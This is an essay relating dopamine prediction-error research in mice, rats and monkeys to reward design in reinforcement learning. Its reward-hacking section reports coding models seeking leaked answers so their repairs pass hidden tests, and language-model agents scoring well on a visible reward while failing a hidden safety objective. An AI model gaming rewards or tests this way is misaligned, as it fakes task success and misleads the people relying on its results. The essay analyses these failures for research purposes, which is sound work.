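# Several teaching signals instead of one: what the brain suggests for the design of AI reward

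## Reward, value and prediction error, and what it means to have more than one of each

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a signal that rates the learner's actions. In the computer version, a program called the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The best-known theory of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, uses the same mathematics. Most AI agents learn from a single reward number, but animals seem to learn from several teaching signals at once. A teaching signal is one that changes what the learner will do or predict in future, rather than only driving its present action. Whether AI designers should copy this arrangement is an open question. It matters for safety as well as performance, because the reward strongly influences what an agent ends up pursuing.

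In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed thirsty mice in a shelter. When a door opened, the mice could cross an arena to reach water, but an unfamiliar object stood at the far end. If a mouse crossed an invisible line, the object charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to the shelter. The object never caused any pain. At first most of the mice fled without drinking, but over several sessions they got better at reaching the water.

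Suppose an engineer had to teach this mouse with one number per moment. The number would have to put water and danger on a common scale, but their relative weights vary with the object and with the mouse's thirst. The mice avoided a large "monster" more than a small one. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* found that water produced a strong rise in dopamine in thirsty mice and a much weaker one in mice that were not thirsty. You also can't tell from a single number what produced it. If the water is worth 10 and the fright −6, the total is 4, but a smaller drink without the fright could also total 4. The total may be all the mouse needs to choose what to do now. If it comes back tomorrow and the monster has gone, it is better off having kept separate values for water and danger.

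### The basic concepts

The state is the agent's situation, so far as the agent can sense it. The policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. After each action the agent finds itself in a new state and receives a reward. What it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

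G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a drink worth 10 counts as 10 if it arrives one step from now, 9 if it arrives in two steps and 8.1 if it arrives in three.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. A state can have a high value even if it gives no reward. Stepping into the shelter doorway earns nothing because there is no water there, but the doorway's value is high because water tends to follow. The part of an agent that learns to predict value is called the critic, and the part that holds the policy is called the actor.

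A critic could wait until the end of each trial and compare its prediction with what arrived. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology in the early 1980s, does not wait. If the predictions are right, the value of a state must on average equal the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the state the agent lands in. Any gap is a prediction error:

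δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the old state and s′ is the new one. The critic then adds a fraction α of the error δ to its estimate, where α is the learning rate: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ. The actor can use the same δ, making an action more likely when a positive error follows it and less likely when a negative one does.

For example, an arena with no monster might have two states, doorway and midway, with a drink worth 10 at the end of the step from midway. All values start at zero, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. On the first trial, the step from doorway to midway produces no error. The drink is unexpected, so the step from midway produces an error of δ = 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, which raises the value of midway from 0 to 5. On the second trial, the step from doorway to midway produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, although no reward has arrived yet.

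| Trial | Error, doorway to midway | New value of doorway | Error at the water | New value of midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| After many | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Water then withheld | 0 | 9 | −10 | 5 |

Once the values have settled, the water itself causes no error, and the error occurs instead at the earliest event that predicts the water. If the mouse cannot foresee when the door will open, that event is the opening. The moment before it has a value near zero, so the opening causes an error of about 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

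### Why neuroscientists matched this error to dopamine

Dopamine comes mainly from cells in two neighbouring clusters in the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They send it to much of the brain, most densely to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions. A single one of these cells in a rat makes roughly half a million contacts, so it is better suited to broadcasting a signal widely than to targeting particular cells.

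In the 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from single dopamine cells in awake monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the recordings with the equation above. Before training, an unexpected drop of juice caused a short burst of firing. The monkeys then learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and after several days the burst came with the light and the juice no longer caused one. If the juice failed to arrive, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light and with no other cue in between. The burst corresponds to the first row of the table, the shift to the surprise at the door, and the dip to the last row. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) had already proposed that dopamine cells signal errors in the prediction of reward and that other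 parts of the brain learn from this signal.

An older behavioural finding, called blocking, also suggests that animals learn from prediction errors. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, even though food still follows. If the rat learned from reward alone, it should connect the sound with the food. Prediction errors would explain why it doesn't, because the light already predicts the food and so the food's arrival produces no error.

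Later experiments strengthened the case that dopamine cells signal prediction error. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that the responses of monkey dopamine cells quantitatively followed the computed error in a task with several steps. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) collects the causal evidence. Experimenters can use light-sensitive proteins to switch dopamine cells on or off with light. Mice come to prefer the place where they receive the stimulation and will press a lever to get it, while silencing the cells can make them avoid a place or an action.

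The model has never fit the data perfectly. Its simplest version predicts that the monkeys' cells will dip at the usual reward time whether the juice comes half a second early or half a second late, but they dipped only when it was late. Bech and colleagues note that in mice the response to a fully predicted reward usually shrinks without disappearing, perhaps because mice judge time less exactly or because their training was shorter. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the original account "probably too simple" and argue that a more general notion of prediction error can explain several of the findings that don't fit it, but not all.

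Others would replace the prediction-error theory. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes a rival from Vijay Namboodiri's group, in which dopamine marks an event as important enough to search memory for its cause. When an unexpected sugar reward keeps recurring, the classic model predicts that the dopamine response will shrink, while the rival predicts that it will grow. Namboodiri's group found that it grew. Joe Paton, whose group reran the tests, replies that prediction-error models with other settings explain most of the same data, so the experiments rule out only one version of the theory. That seems a fair reply, but, as Namboodiri also points out, a family of models flexible enough to fit any result explains less.

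The paper by Schultz and colleagues that made the single error signal famous argued that the brain also needs other signals. The cells they recorded behaved much alike and responded in the same way to apple and to juice, so the signal looked like a single number. It also seemed to leave out punishment, since puffs of air and drops of salt water did not set off the same bursts. They warned that a single broadcast number might suffice only where choices are few. A learner that cannot tell which kind of reward changed the number might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

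### Four places where an agent can have more than one

"Several signals" can mean at least four things. The first is several rewards. A designer can give the agent a vector reward, with one number for each objective, instead of a scalar reward, which is a single number per step. For the mouse, the vector would contain 10 for water and −6 for fright.

An agent can also have several critics, one for each component of the reward. Midway across the arena, an agent with several critics predicts 10 for water and −6 for fright, while an agent with one critic predicts only the total, 4.

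A learner can also have several prediction errors, including errors about things other than reward, such as what it will see next or which action it is about to take. In animals, errors or error-like signals can differ by brain region. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded to the monster's charge and not to water, while dopamine in the region next to it responded to water and not to the charge. The signals may also follow different formulas. In the same kind of task, *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum* reports that dopamine in the lower striatum behaved like a temporal-difference error about progress towards the current goal, while dopamine in the tail simply tracked how near the threat was and where it lay.

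Finally, several controllers can compete to select the action. A habit, a plan and an escape reflex may each favour a different one, and some arbitration process has to determine which prevails and by how much.

These are independent design choices. A designer can measure water and fright as separate rewards and add them up before passing the total to a single critic. Any rule that turns several rewards or values into one number is called a scalarisation, and the most common is the weighted sum. Engineers often train several critics on the same reward and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. An agent with a single reward may also learn from its errors in predicting the next camera image, and a planner and a habit system can compete for control of an agent even when both use the same reward.

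Nor does splitting a signal change behaviour by itself. Suppose that one day both the water and the monster are missing. The water critic, which predicted 10, registers an error of −10. The threat critic, which predicted −6, registers +6. The sum is −4, exactly the error that a single critic with a prediction of 4 would have made. This holds generally, provided both critics use the same discount factor and judge the same policy:

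(r₁ + r₂) + γ(V₁′ + V₂′) − (V₁ + V₂) = δ₁ + δ₂

The two-critic agent has learned more, because it knows that both the water and the danger are gone. But if its actor receives only the sum, the push on its behaviour is the same −4. The extra knowledge helps only when something uses the separate parts, such as a change in the weights or a hard limit on one component. The argument that AI should have many rewards because the brain has many signals is therefore incomplete until it specifies where the separate signals enter and how the agent uses them.

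### Reward hacking and goal robustness

Reward hacking, one failure that a better design might prevent, means obtaining high measured reward in a way the designers did not want. It can happen because designers rarely measure what they want directly and instead use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in.

Developers train coding models, for example, to repair faulty software and reward them when the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for a correct repair, but a repair copied from someone else passes too. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current models hard repair tasks after cutting off the internet and removing the official fixes. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to earlier training environments that leaked answers, so that finding an answer earned the same reward as working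 it out. This is plausible, but the records of the runs show only what the models did, not how they learned to do it. More training on the same kind of reward may not help. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models in much simpler puzzles scored well on the visible reward and badly on a hidden safety objective, and reinforcement learning did not correct the failures.

Goal robustness is the degree to which an agent keeps pursuing the intended goal in situations that differ from training. An agent can fail at this even when its reward is entirely correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, where the only reward came from reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran skilfully past the obstacles to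 the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agent had learned the easier of the two. Its critic had learned a different stand-in for the goal than its actor had, so even an agent with one reward and one critic can contain more than one stand-in for the goal.

Varying the training levels greatly reduced the problem, even when only 2% of them had the coin placed at random. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

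The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek one coloured shape in a maze, then in most cases a second, and afterwards offered them pairs of objects they had never had to choose between. A single score for each object predicted which of the two the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Features of the first goal still attracted the agents to some extent, even when the second stage of training no longer rewarded those features. These are small agents in toy mazes, but the result suggests that the latest reward does not completely erase the effects of earlier ones.

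### From the brain to the design of AI reward

Whether the brain's several teaching signals give a reason to design AI reward differently may well depend on which of the two failures we want to prevent. Several rewards might help against reward hacking because a trick that inflates one could show up in another. That requires that the rewards not share a flaw and that the agent be unable to offset a loss on one with a gain on another. Adding rewards looks less promising, at first glance, against the CoinRun failure. A reward for the coin and another for reaching the end of the level would have risen together in every training level, so the two would have taught the agent no more than either did alone.

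Animals have separate signals for threat and reward, but an experimenter can still capture their behaviour through a single channel. Schultz and colleagues recall that rats with an electrode in the reward circuitry often chose stimulation over food and sex. Bech and colleagues describe how some mice kept pressing a lever for dopamine stimulation even when each dose came with a foot shock. These results count against the strong claim that a learner with several signals is safe when one is corrupted. But both experiments drive the reward circuitry directly, which hardly anything does in the wild, so they do not show that having several signals is useless under ordinary conditions.

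The brain shows that learning from several signals is possible, but not which of the brain's features protects the animal's goals, if any does, or whether the same feature would protect an artificial agent with a different body, a different history and a reward written by people. Finding out whether it would requires comparing artificial agents that have one reward with others that have several, under the same opportunities to cheat and the same changes of situation.

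## The brain's separate signals for reward, action, novelty and information

The number of teaching signals in the brain depends partly on how you count them. Dopamine recordings from two places can differ because the cells encode errors about different things, in which case the animal learns from several signals at once. The recordings can also differ because each group of cells encodes its own part of a single error about reward. The brain would then look much more like an ordinary AI agent with a very rich input.

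### Reward

The best-documented signal is still the reward prediction error, which occurs when a reward is better than predicted or a cue raises the prediction. As Bech and colleagues describe, cells in the ventral tegmental area send it mainly to the ventral striatum (also called the nucleus accumbens), while cells in the substantia nigra send it to the dorsal striatum. Silencing the ventral tegmental cells can stop a natural reward from reinforcing behaviour. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* collects the stimulation and silencing results and notes that most of the stimulation experiments measured only behaviour, so they did not show that dopamine creates the stored values that the theory requires in downstream cells.

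Whether this error also covers punishment depends on the cells and the setting. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, recorded from monkeys that had learned to expect either a drink or a puff of air in the face. Some dopamine cells fired more for cues that predicted the drink and less for cues that predicted the puff, as a single value error should. Others fired more for both. Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner*, found that the pattern in mice depended on how plentiful rewards were. When rewards were scarce, punishment inhibited most of the cells, and an odour that predicted both reward and punishment produced a response that matched their combined value. When rewards were plentiful, a quick burst of firing to punishment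 masked these effects. So at least when rewards are scarce, these cells' responses reflect a total that already combines good and bad outcomes, much like an engineer's weighted sum.

### Actions

An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its situation predicted that action, whatever the outcome was worth:

δ = a − A(s)

Here a is 1 for the action the animal took, and A(s) is how strongly situation s predicts that action. After each trial, A(s) moves a small fraction of the way towards a. Suppose a mouse turns left every time it hears a low sound, A(s) starts at zero and the fraction is 0.01. The error falls from 1 on the first trial to about 0.37 after a hundred trials and 0.05 after three hundred. The formula doesn't include reward, so the errors would be the same if the mouse turned left every time but never got a drink.

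Theorists had proposed such a signal to explain habits. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for it in mice learning to sort sounds. A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard half a second of short overlapping tones, mostly low (5–10 kHz) or mostly high (20–40 kHz). Water was available at the left port after one kind of sound and at the right port after the other.

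The group measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Ventral dopamine rose when water came and dipped when it didn't. Dopamine in the tail hardly changed at the outcome, but rose when the mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain, for example to the right when the sensor was on the left. This rise was much the same when the experimenters left the sound out, so the sound did not cause it. The sound also had no clear effect on tail dopamine when they played it as the mouse walked back to the centre or wandered around an open arena.

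A signal that simply accompanied movement would also fit these results, so the group tested what an error should do:

- It should shrink with practice. The tail signal did, and changes in the mice's speed and turning explained only a minor part of the decline.
- It should be smaller if the mouse made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. It was.
- It should grow when a familiar movement follows an unfamiliar cue. When the experimenters replaced one of the sounds with white noise, the tail signal grew, while the ventral response to the cue shrank because the noise did not yet predict water.
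- It should ignore value. Tripling the water or withholding it made no detectable difference in the tail, and neither did making one port worth three times as much as before. Both changed the ventral signal.

The last test calls for some caution because Greenstreet and colleagues excluded mice partly by the property under test. They left out eight mice whose "tail" recordings showed reward responses, because earlier work had not found any there. The exclusion is reasonable, since they examined the brains of six of the eight and found that the optical fibre had missed the tail in every case.

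Mice that lost the tail before training learned more slowly and reached a lower final level of performance, and so did mice that lost only the dopamine cells that project there. A drug that silenced the tail also made trained mice perform worse, but the same drug in the dorsomedial striatum (the upper part, near the midline) did not. Researchers also used another drug in the tail to block a receptor involved in strengthening connections between cells. This impaired mice that were still learning but did not affect trained mice.

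The group used light to release dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain for 150 milliseconds at the start of trials in which the sound called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice came to favour that opposite side. The stimulated trials showed no immediate bias, so the light changed later choices rather than directly causing a turn. Stimulation at the moment of the outcome had no such effect. In a free-choice test the pattern reversed, and mice came to prefer a port that brought ventral stimulation but not one that brought tail stimulation. Mice also neither sought nor avoided a place where they received tail stimulation. This is perhaps the most interesting result for a designer, because it suggests that a signal can shape what an animal learns to do even if the animal doesn't want the signal.

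Natural variation in the tail response was consistent with these results. After a trial with a larger response, mice were more likely to repeat their choice, especially when the next sound was ambiguous, and their path to the port was more similar. But these analyses used only four and six mice.

#### Why repeating yourself can help

A learner that only repeats its past actions is useless in the group's computer model. The model has two controllers, and both receive the sound. One is an actor that learns from reward errors, with a critic that predicts the reward. The other learns only from action errors. On each trial, the model adds the two controllers' outputs and some random noise, then takes the action with the highest total.

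With only the action-error controller, the model never learns the task. It begins by choosing left and right equally often for each sound, so it strengthens both responses equally and stays at chance. The model does learn with only the reward controller, and it learns faster with both. Adding the action-error controller doesn't speed up learning at first, because random choices give the action error nothing consistent to strengthen. Once reward errors have shifted the choices towards the correct port, the action error strengthens whichever response has become common, which is now usually the correct one.

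In the model, control can also pass from one system to the other. Earlier models needed a separate arbiter for this. Greenstreet and colleagues instead let the reward actor's connections decay, and the action-error controller gradually took over. Earlier work on the striatum gave them some grounds for this, but the decay is still an assumption, so the model does not show that the brain transfers control this way.

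They did, however, find a similar handover in mice when they used light to silence the tail's output cells at different stages of training. Silencing them early on made no difference. The effect on choices began to grow consistently only once the mice were getting more than about 65% of trials right (chance is 50%). Intact mice and mice lacking this brain region had begun to diverge at a comparable stage. The tail seems to matter only once there is a consistent response to store.

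This keeps the animal's learned responses stable. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the corresponding region in monkeys, where learned responses lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement. But the action error would store a consistent mistake just as well. It doesn't define a goal, so the responses it maintains serve whatever goal the reward system was serving when they became common. Engineers would call this an auxiliary signal, one that helps an agent learn but isn't something the agent should pursue.

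Some error signals about an animal's own behaviour include a standard of success. The Transmitter describes work from Jesse Goldberg's laboratory in which dopamine in songbirds signalled errors in the bird's singing, which can be better or worse than the bird expected. When a potential mate answered the male, his dopamine cells stopped responding to water and to his own song and responded to her call instead.

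Greenstreet and colleagues found both action prediction errors and responses to threat in the tail of the striatum in the same mice. They suggest that two genetically distinct groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals, but they did not test this.

### Events with no value

Animals also learn which events go together when no reward or punishment is involved. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine in rats during this kind of learning. The researchers presented neutral cues in fixed pairs, A followed by B and C followed by D, with no food and no task. All four cues were equally new and none was linked to reward, but only B and D were predictable.

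At first each cue produced a similar peak of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The peaks shrank with repetition, as they would if dopamine signaled novelty, but those for B and D shrank faster and further. The dorsomedial striatum showed a weaker and slower version of the same pattern.

Tests on two more groups of rats helped rule out simpler explanations. With five rats, the experimenters reversed the order within each pair after training. The response to B and D had almost disappeared by then, but it returned at once when these cues came first and nothing predicted them. With six other rats, the experimenters swapped the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. Every cue was still familiar and in its usual position, but dopamine rose again, over a few seconds rather than at once. The rats must have learned which cue would follow, not just that some cue would.

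In the next phase, B came before food, and dopamine at the same sites behaved like an ordinary reward error. Finally, the experimenters presented A, which had never come before food. Rats with an intact orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in inference, went to the food port more for A than for C, so they had combined what they learned in the two earlier phases. Rats with that region inactivated did not go to the port more for A.

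In the final test, the intact rats' dopamine responses to A and C unexpectedly did not differ, even though their behaviour did and an earlier study had found a difference in dopamine cell firing. The recordings are also correlational. Among the six intact rats, those whose responses to B and D had shrunk most later showed the clearest preference for A, but six animals is very few. Earlier experiments that switched dopamine cells on and off had shown that their activity affects this kind of learning, but not whether it acts as an error signal or merely permits learning. Together, the recordings and those experiments make a reasonable case for an error signal.

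Rewards also have properties unrelated to how good they are. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* that dopamine cells in rats fired more both when a reward contained extra drops and when its flavour changed.

If dopamine in one place rises for extra food, a new flavour and an out-of-place cue, the cells that receive it would need other inputs to distinguish these events. Dopamine sensors average over many dopamine fibres, so Costa and colleagues' data can't show whether the same dopamine cells carry both kinds of error.

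### Novelty

Animals are more ambivalent about novelty than the agents in many reinforcement-learning models, which approach new things because novelty is treated as a reward or a sign of one to come. Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, put an unfamiliar object in a large arena and tracked 26 mice. Every mouse at first approached nose first, keeping its tail away from the object, and then retreated. Some mice later relaxed and exposed their tails to the object, while others never did. Mice that already knew the object, and were only surprised to find it there, relaxed much sooner.

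Dopamine rose in the tail of the striatum around the moment a mouse began to retreat from an object. Mice with larger responses spent less time near the object and took longer to relax. When researchers destroyed the dopamine cells that project to the tail, the mice still began cautiously, but more of them went on to engage with the object.

Akiti and colleagues explain this with the temporal-difference rule, using threat in place of reward. The mouse starts by predicting that the object is dangerous, and it predicts more threat from a more striking object. Suppose the initial threat prediction for a harmless object is 6, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. On the first visit, the step from nearby to the object produces a threat error of 0.9 × 6 − 0 = 5.4, which raises the prediction for the nearby spot from 0 to 2.7. The object then does no harm, so the prediction for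 the object falls from 6 to 3. The prediction for the nearby spot is still 2.7 after the second visit, falls to about 2.0 after the third, and eventually returns to zero.

So the mouse first becomes more afraid of coming close, although nothing bad has happened. If it stays away whenever the prediction exceeds 2.5, it will leave after one visit and never find out that the object is harmless. If its initial guess is 4, the prediction never exceeds 1.8, so the mouse keeps visiting and learns that the object is harmless. A modest difference in the starting guess can produce a lasting difference in behaviour. The full model also includes the mouse's uncertainty, which explains the cautious approaches at the beginning.

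The guess disappears with experience and leaves the final prediction correct, so it is not an extra punishment and is less of a separate objective than the term "novelty signal" might suggest. Akiti and colleagues argue that the tail responds to the object's physical intensity rather than its novelty as such. They found that a different model, in which dopamine promotes investigation until the object becomes too striking, also reproduces varied behaviour.

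Studies disagree somewhat about responses to novelty in the ventral striatum. Akiti and colleagues cite earlier work in which dopamine cells that project to this region did not, on average, respond to new stimuli, while Costa and colleagues saw clear responses to new cues there in rats. Differences in species, cues and methods could explain this, but nobody seems to have run a direct comparison.

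### Advance information

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, tested whether monkeys want to know what they will get even if knowing changes nothing. Two monkeys chose between coloured targets by looking at them. One colour led to a symbol that revealed the size of the coming drink, and the other led to a meaningless symbol. A few seconds after choosing, the monkeys received either a large or a small drink, with equal probability whichever target they had chosen. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

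A second task tested whether the monkeys wanted to know the drink's size because it helped them prepare to drink. Every trial revealed the size well before the drink came, so the monkeys were choosing only between knowing now and knowing slightly later. Both still chose to know now, and they switched colours when the experimenters reversed the colours' meanings.

The group recorded from 47 probable dopamine cells that responded to the value of water. These cells also fired more for the target that predicted information than for the one that did not. An error in predicting water alone should not produce this difference, because both targets predict the same average amount. If the large drink is worth 10 and the small one 2, that average is 6. The difference in firing was larger in the monkey that wanted information more, and in the other monkey it was larger in sessions when that monkey's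 preference for information was stronger.

Later work broadly agrees. The review *To know or not to know?* reports that humans and monkeys both want information more when they are more uncertain, and value it more the earlier it comes. It also cites evidence that dopamine cells encode this value.

It is less clear that information is a reward in its own right. As Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge, the monkeys may have weighted good news more heavily than bad. If the cue for the large drink counted as 12 instead of 10, the informative target would be worth 7 rather than 6, even if knowledge had no value of its own. *The value of what's to come*, a brain-imaging study of people, supports a different account, in which looking forward to a reward is itself pleasant. Activity in the dopamine regions of the midbrain followed a single error that combined the reward with the pleasure of anticipating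 it. On either account, information seems to be part of the reward error rather than a separate error sent somewhere else. None of these studies switched the dopamine cells on or off, so they do not show that dopamine causes the preference for information.

### One reward error spread over many features

The variety of dopamine responses may have a simpler explanation. According to The Transmitter, Ben Engelhard, then working with Ilana Witten and Nathaniel Daw at Princeton, recorded from dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area while mice moved through a virtual maze. Daw expected the ordinary reward error to explain the results, but some cells responded to what the mouse saw and others to its movements. The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* described the same puzzle, in which cells respond to reward errors in much the same way but vary enormously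 in their responses linked to behaviour.

Daw, Witten and their colleagues then proposed the feature-specific model. A critic with many inputs can compute value as a weighted sum of features of the situation, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. In the standard account, every dopamine cell receives the total. In the feature-specific model, each cell receives mainly one feature and computes an error from that feature's share of the value:

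δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ(s′) − φᵢ(s))

N is the number of channels and wᵢ is how much feature i contributes to predicted reward. The errors add up to exactly the single error of the standard theory.

Suppose there are two features, a light with weight 6 and a tone with weight 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. When both come on, the light cell's error is 5.4 and the tone cell's is 1.8. Someone recording from the two cells might well conclude that one signals lights and the other, more weakly, signals tones. A drink worth 10 then arrives as the light and tone go off. Each cell's error includes half the reward, so the light cell's error is 5 − 6 = −1 and the tone cell's is 5 − 2 = 3. These add up to 2, the same error a single critic would have if it predicted 8 and the drink was worth 10.

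This resembles the separate water and threat critics described earlier, since in both cases the parts add up to the whole. But each of those critics had its own reward, while here every channel shares the same one, so the brain would have a single objective even though it computes many errors.

The two explanations make different predictions:

| Event | Parts of one reward error | Separate errors |
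|---|---|---|
| A reward arrives | Every cell responds | Only reward cells respond |
| A cue appears that makes reward less likely | Cells tuned to the cue respond less than when it makes reward more likely | Cells that report the cue respond equally in both cases |
| A familiar action follows a new cue | The response falls, because the new cue predicts little reward | Action cells respond more |
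| A worthless event becomes predictable | No consistent change | The response shrinks |

The data from the ventral tegmental area favour a single error. The mice in the virtual maze saw towers on the left and right and received a reward for turning towards the side with more of them. A correct choice became more likely when a new tower appeared on the side that already had more, and less likely when it appeared on the other side. Cells tuned to towers on one side responded much more strongly when the tower added to that side's lead. The cells also responded fairly uniformly to reward, while the effect of expecting the reward varied widely between cells, as in the example of the light and tone.

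*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* reports a similar partial error in the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum. Dopamine there matched the reward minus what the visible stimulus predicted, leaving out predictions from other inputs.

In the tail of the striatum, Greenstreet and colleagues found almost no response to reward, and the response to a familiar movement rose when the cue was new and predicted less. Both results go against the single-error account. The Princeton group offers the model mainly to explain differences between neighbouring cells and accepts that distant regions may receive different signals. Costa and colleagues' results are also hard to explain with the model, because a feature with no link to reward should have a weight near zero and therefore little response to shrink. The model does allow accidental weights. These might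 explain a response to a neutral cue, but not why the response should return when the cue follows the wrong partner.

Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, pointed out another weakness of the single-error account. He told The Transmitter that the feature-specific model matches the general pattern of the data but not the precise numbers.

Even if there is only one reward error, it could matter that its parts go to different places. Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, showed mice striped patterns before the mice had received any reward in the task. Dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum already responded to patterns on the opposite side. Mice with stronger responses later learned more about patterns on that side. Stimulating dopamine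 there when such a pattern appeared also improved performance on it. They suggest that each region has a head start in learning about certain features, which makes a new task with many irrelevant details more manageable.

Blocking can test how separate the parts remain. A light that predicts food should block learning about a sound if the errors mix on their way back to the striatum, but not if lights and sounds have separate channels all the way.

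The brain's separate signals have to be counted region by region, because I think one number for the whole brain would oversimplify the evidence.

The action error in the tail looks like a second teaching signal, but the variety within the ventral tegmental area can probably be explained without one.

### Optimists, pessimists and different time horizons

Dopamine cells also differ in how they predict reward. Dabney and colleagues (2020) found that some cells in mice make optimistic predictions and others make pessimistic ones. Suppose a drink is worth 2 or 10 with equal probability. A cell that learns equally from good and bad surprises settles on a prediction of 6. One that learns three times as much from good surprises settles on 8, and one with the opposite bias settles on 4. A drink worth 7 would then fall below the optimistic prediction and exceed the pessimistic one. Together, such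 cells can represent the range of possible rewards and not just the average.

Masset and colleagues (2025) and Sousa and colleagues (2025) found that the cells also differ in how steeply they discount the future. This difference helps to separate a reward's timing from its size. With a discount factor of 0.9, a drink worth 10 in three steps and a drink worth 8.1 in one step both have a value of 8.1. With a factor of 0.5, the first is worth 2.5 and the second is still worth 8.1.

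Cells whose predictions range from optimistic to pessimistic, and from short-term to long-term, tell an animal more about its future reward, which it could use to be more careful or more patient. But all the cells predict the same reward. If that reward were a poor proxy for what the animal needed, they would all learn from the same faulty signal.

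## How threat competes with reward in animals, and whether it is a model for AI constraints

The dopamine cells that project to the tail of the striatum respond to danger and hardly at all to reward, which makes them the best candidate in the dopamine system for a signal with a separate objective. Engineers who want an agent to earn reward without doing damage sometimes give it a constraint, which is a limit on damage, measured separately from reward. A constraint has to hold however large the reward is, so fear is an imperfect model for one. A mouse that has met a frightening object often enough will run past it for a drink.

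### Learning from threat

Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, compared dopamine activity in the tail and in the ventral striatum as mice met pleasant and unpleasant events:

| Event | Ventral striatum | Tail of the striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Rises, more for larger drinks | Changes little |
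| Puff of air | Falls | Rises |
| Loud tone | Changes little | Rises, more for louder tones |
| Bitter taste | Falls | Changes little |
| Expected water doesn't come | Falls | Changes little |

The tail signal doesn't track bad outcomes in general. Siciliano, Mills and Tye (2018), in *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling*, suggest that it responds to events that could mean imminent bodily harm. A rush of air may come from a predator, while a bitter taste only gives the animal a reason to drink somewhere else.

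*Multiple Dopamine Systems* (Watabe-Uchida and Uchida, 2019) describes how the group tested what the signal does. Mice chose between two water ports, and the experimenters used light to activate dopamine cells while the mouse drank at one of them. Mice later chose that port more often if the light had activated the ventral cells, and less often if it had activated the tail cells. When the experimenters destroyed the tail cells, mice no longer avoided a port where they received air puffs, but they still learned to avoid a port with bitter or smaller drinks.

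Greenstreet and colleagues, who found action prediction errors in the same region, saw no such avoidance when they stimulated the tail. The two laboratories may have activated different mixtures of cells, or the same cells at different strengths, but nobody has established why their results differ.

The tail signal could be a threat prediction error, which is the reward error with threat in place of reward. With T(s) for the threat predicted in situation s:

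δ = threat + γT(s′) − T(s)

The tail signal differs from this formula in two ways. It rises for new things before the mouse has learned anything about them, and it doesn't dip when a predicted air puff doesn't come. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida regard both as useful adjustments. An animal that wrongly approaches a predator may not survive, so it makes sense to start with a high threat prediction and to be slow to give it up.

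Suppose a mouse predicts a threat of 6 and then has ten safe encounters in a row. If it learns from both safe and dangerous surprises at a rate of 0.5, its prediction falls below 0.01. If it learns from safe surprises a tenth as fast, the prediction is still about 3.6. A single critic could also learn slowly from pleasant surprises, but it would then take longer to learn that a port had started to give more water. Separate systems can each have their own learning rate and starting guess, which is perhaps the best argument for them.

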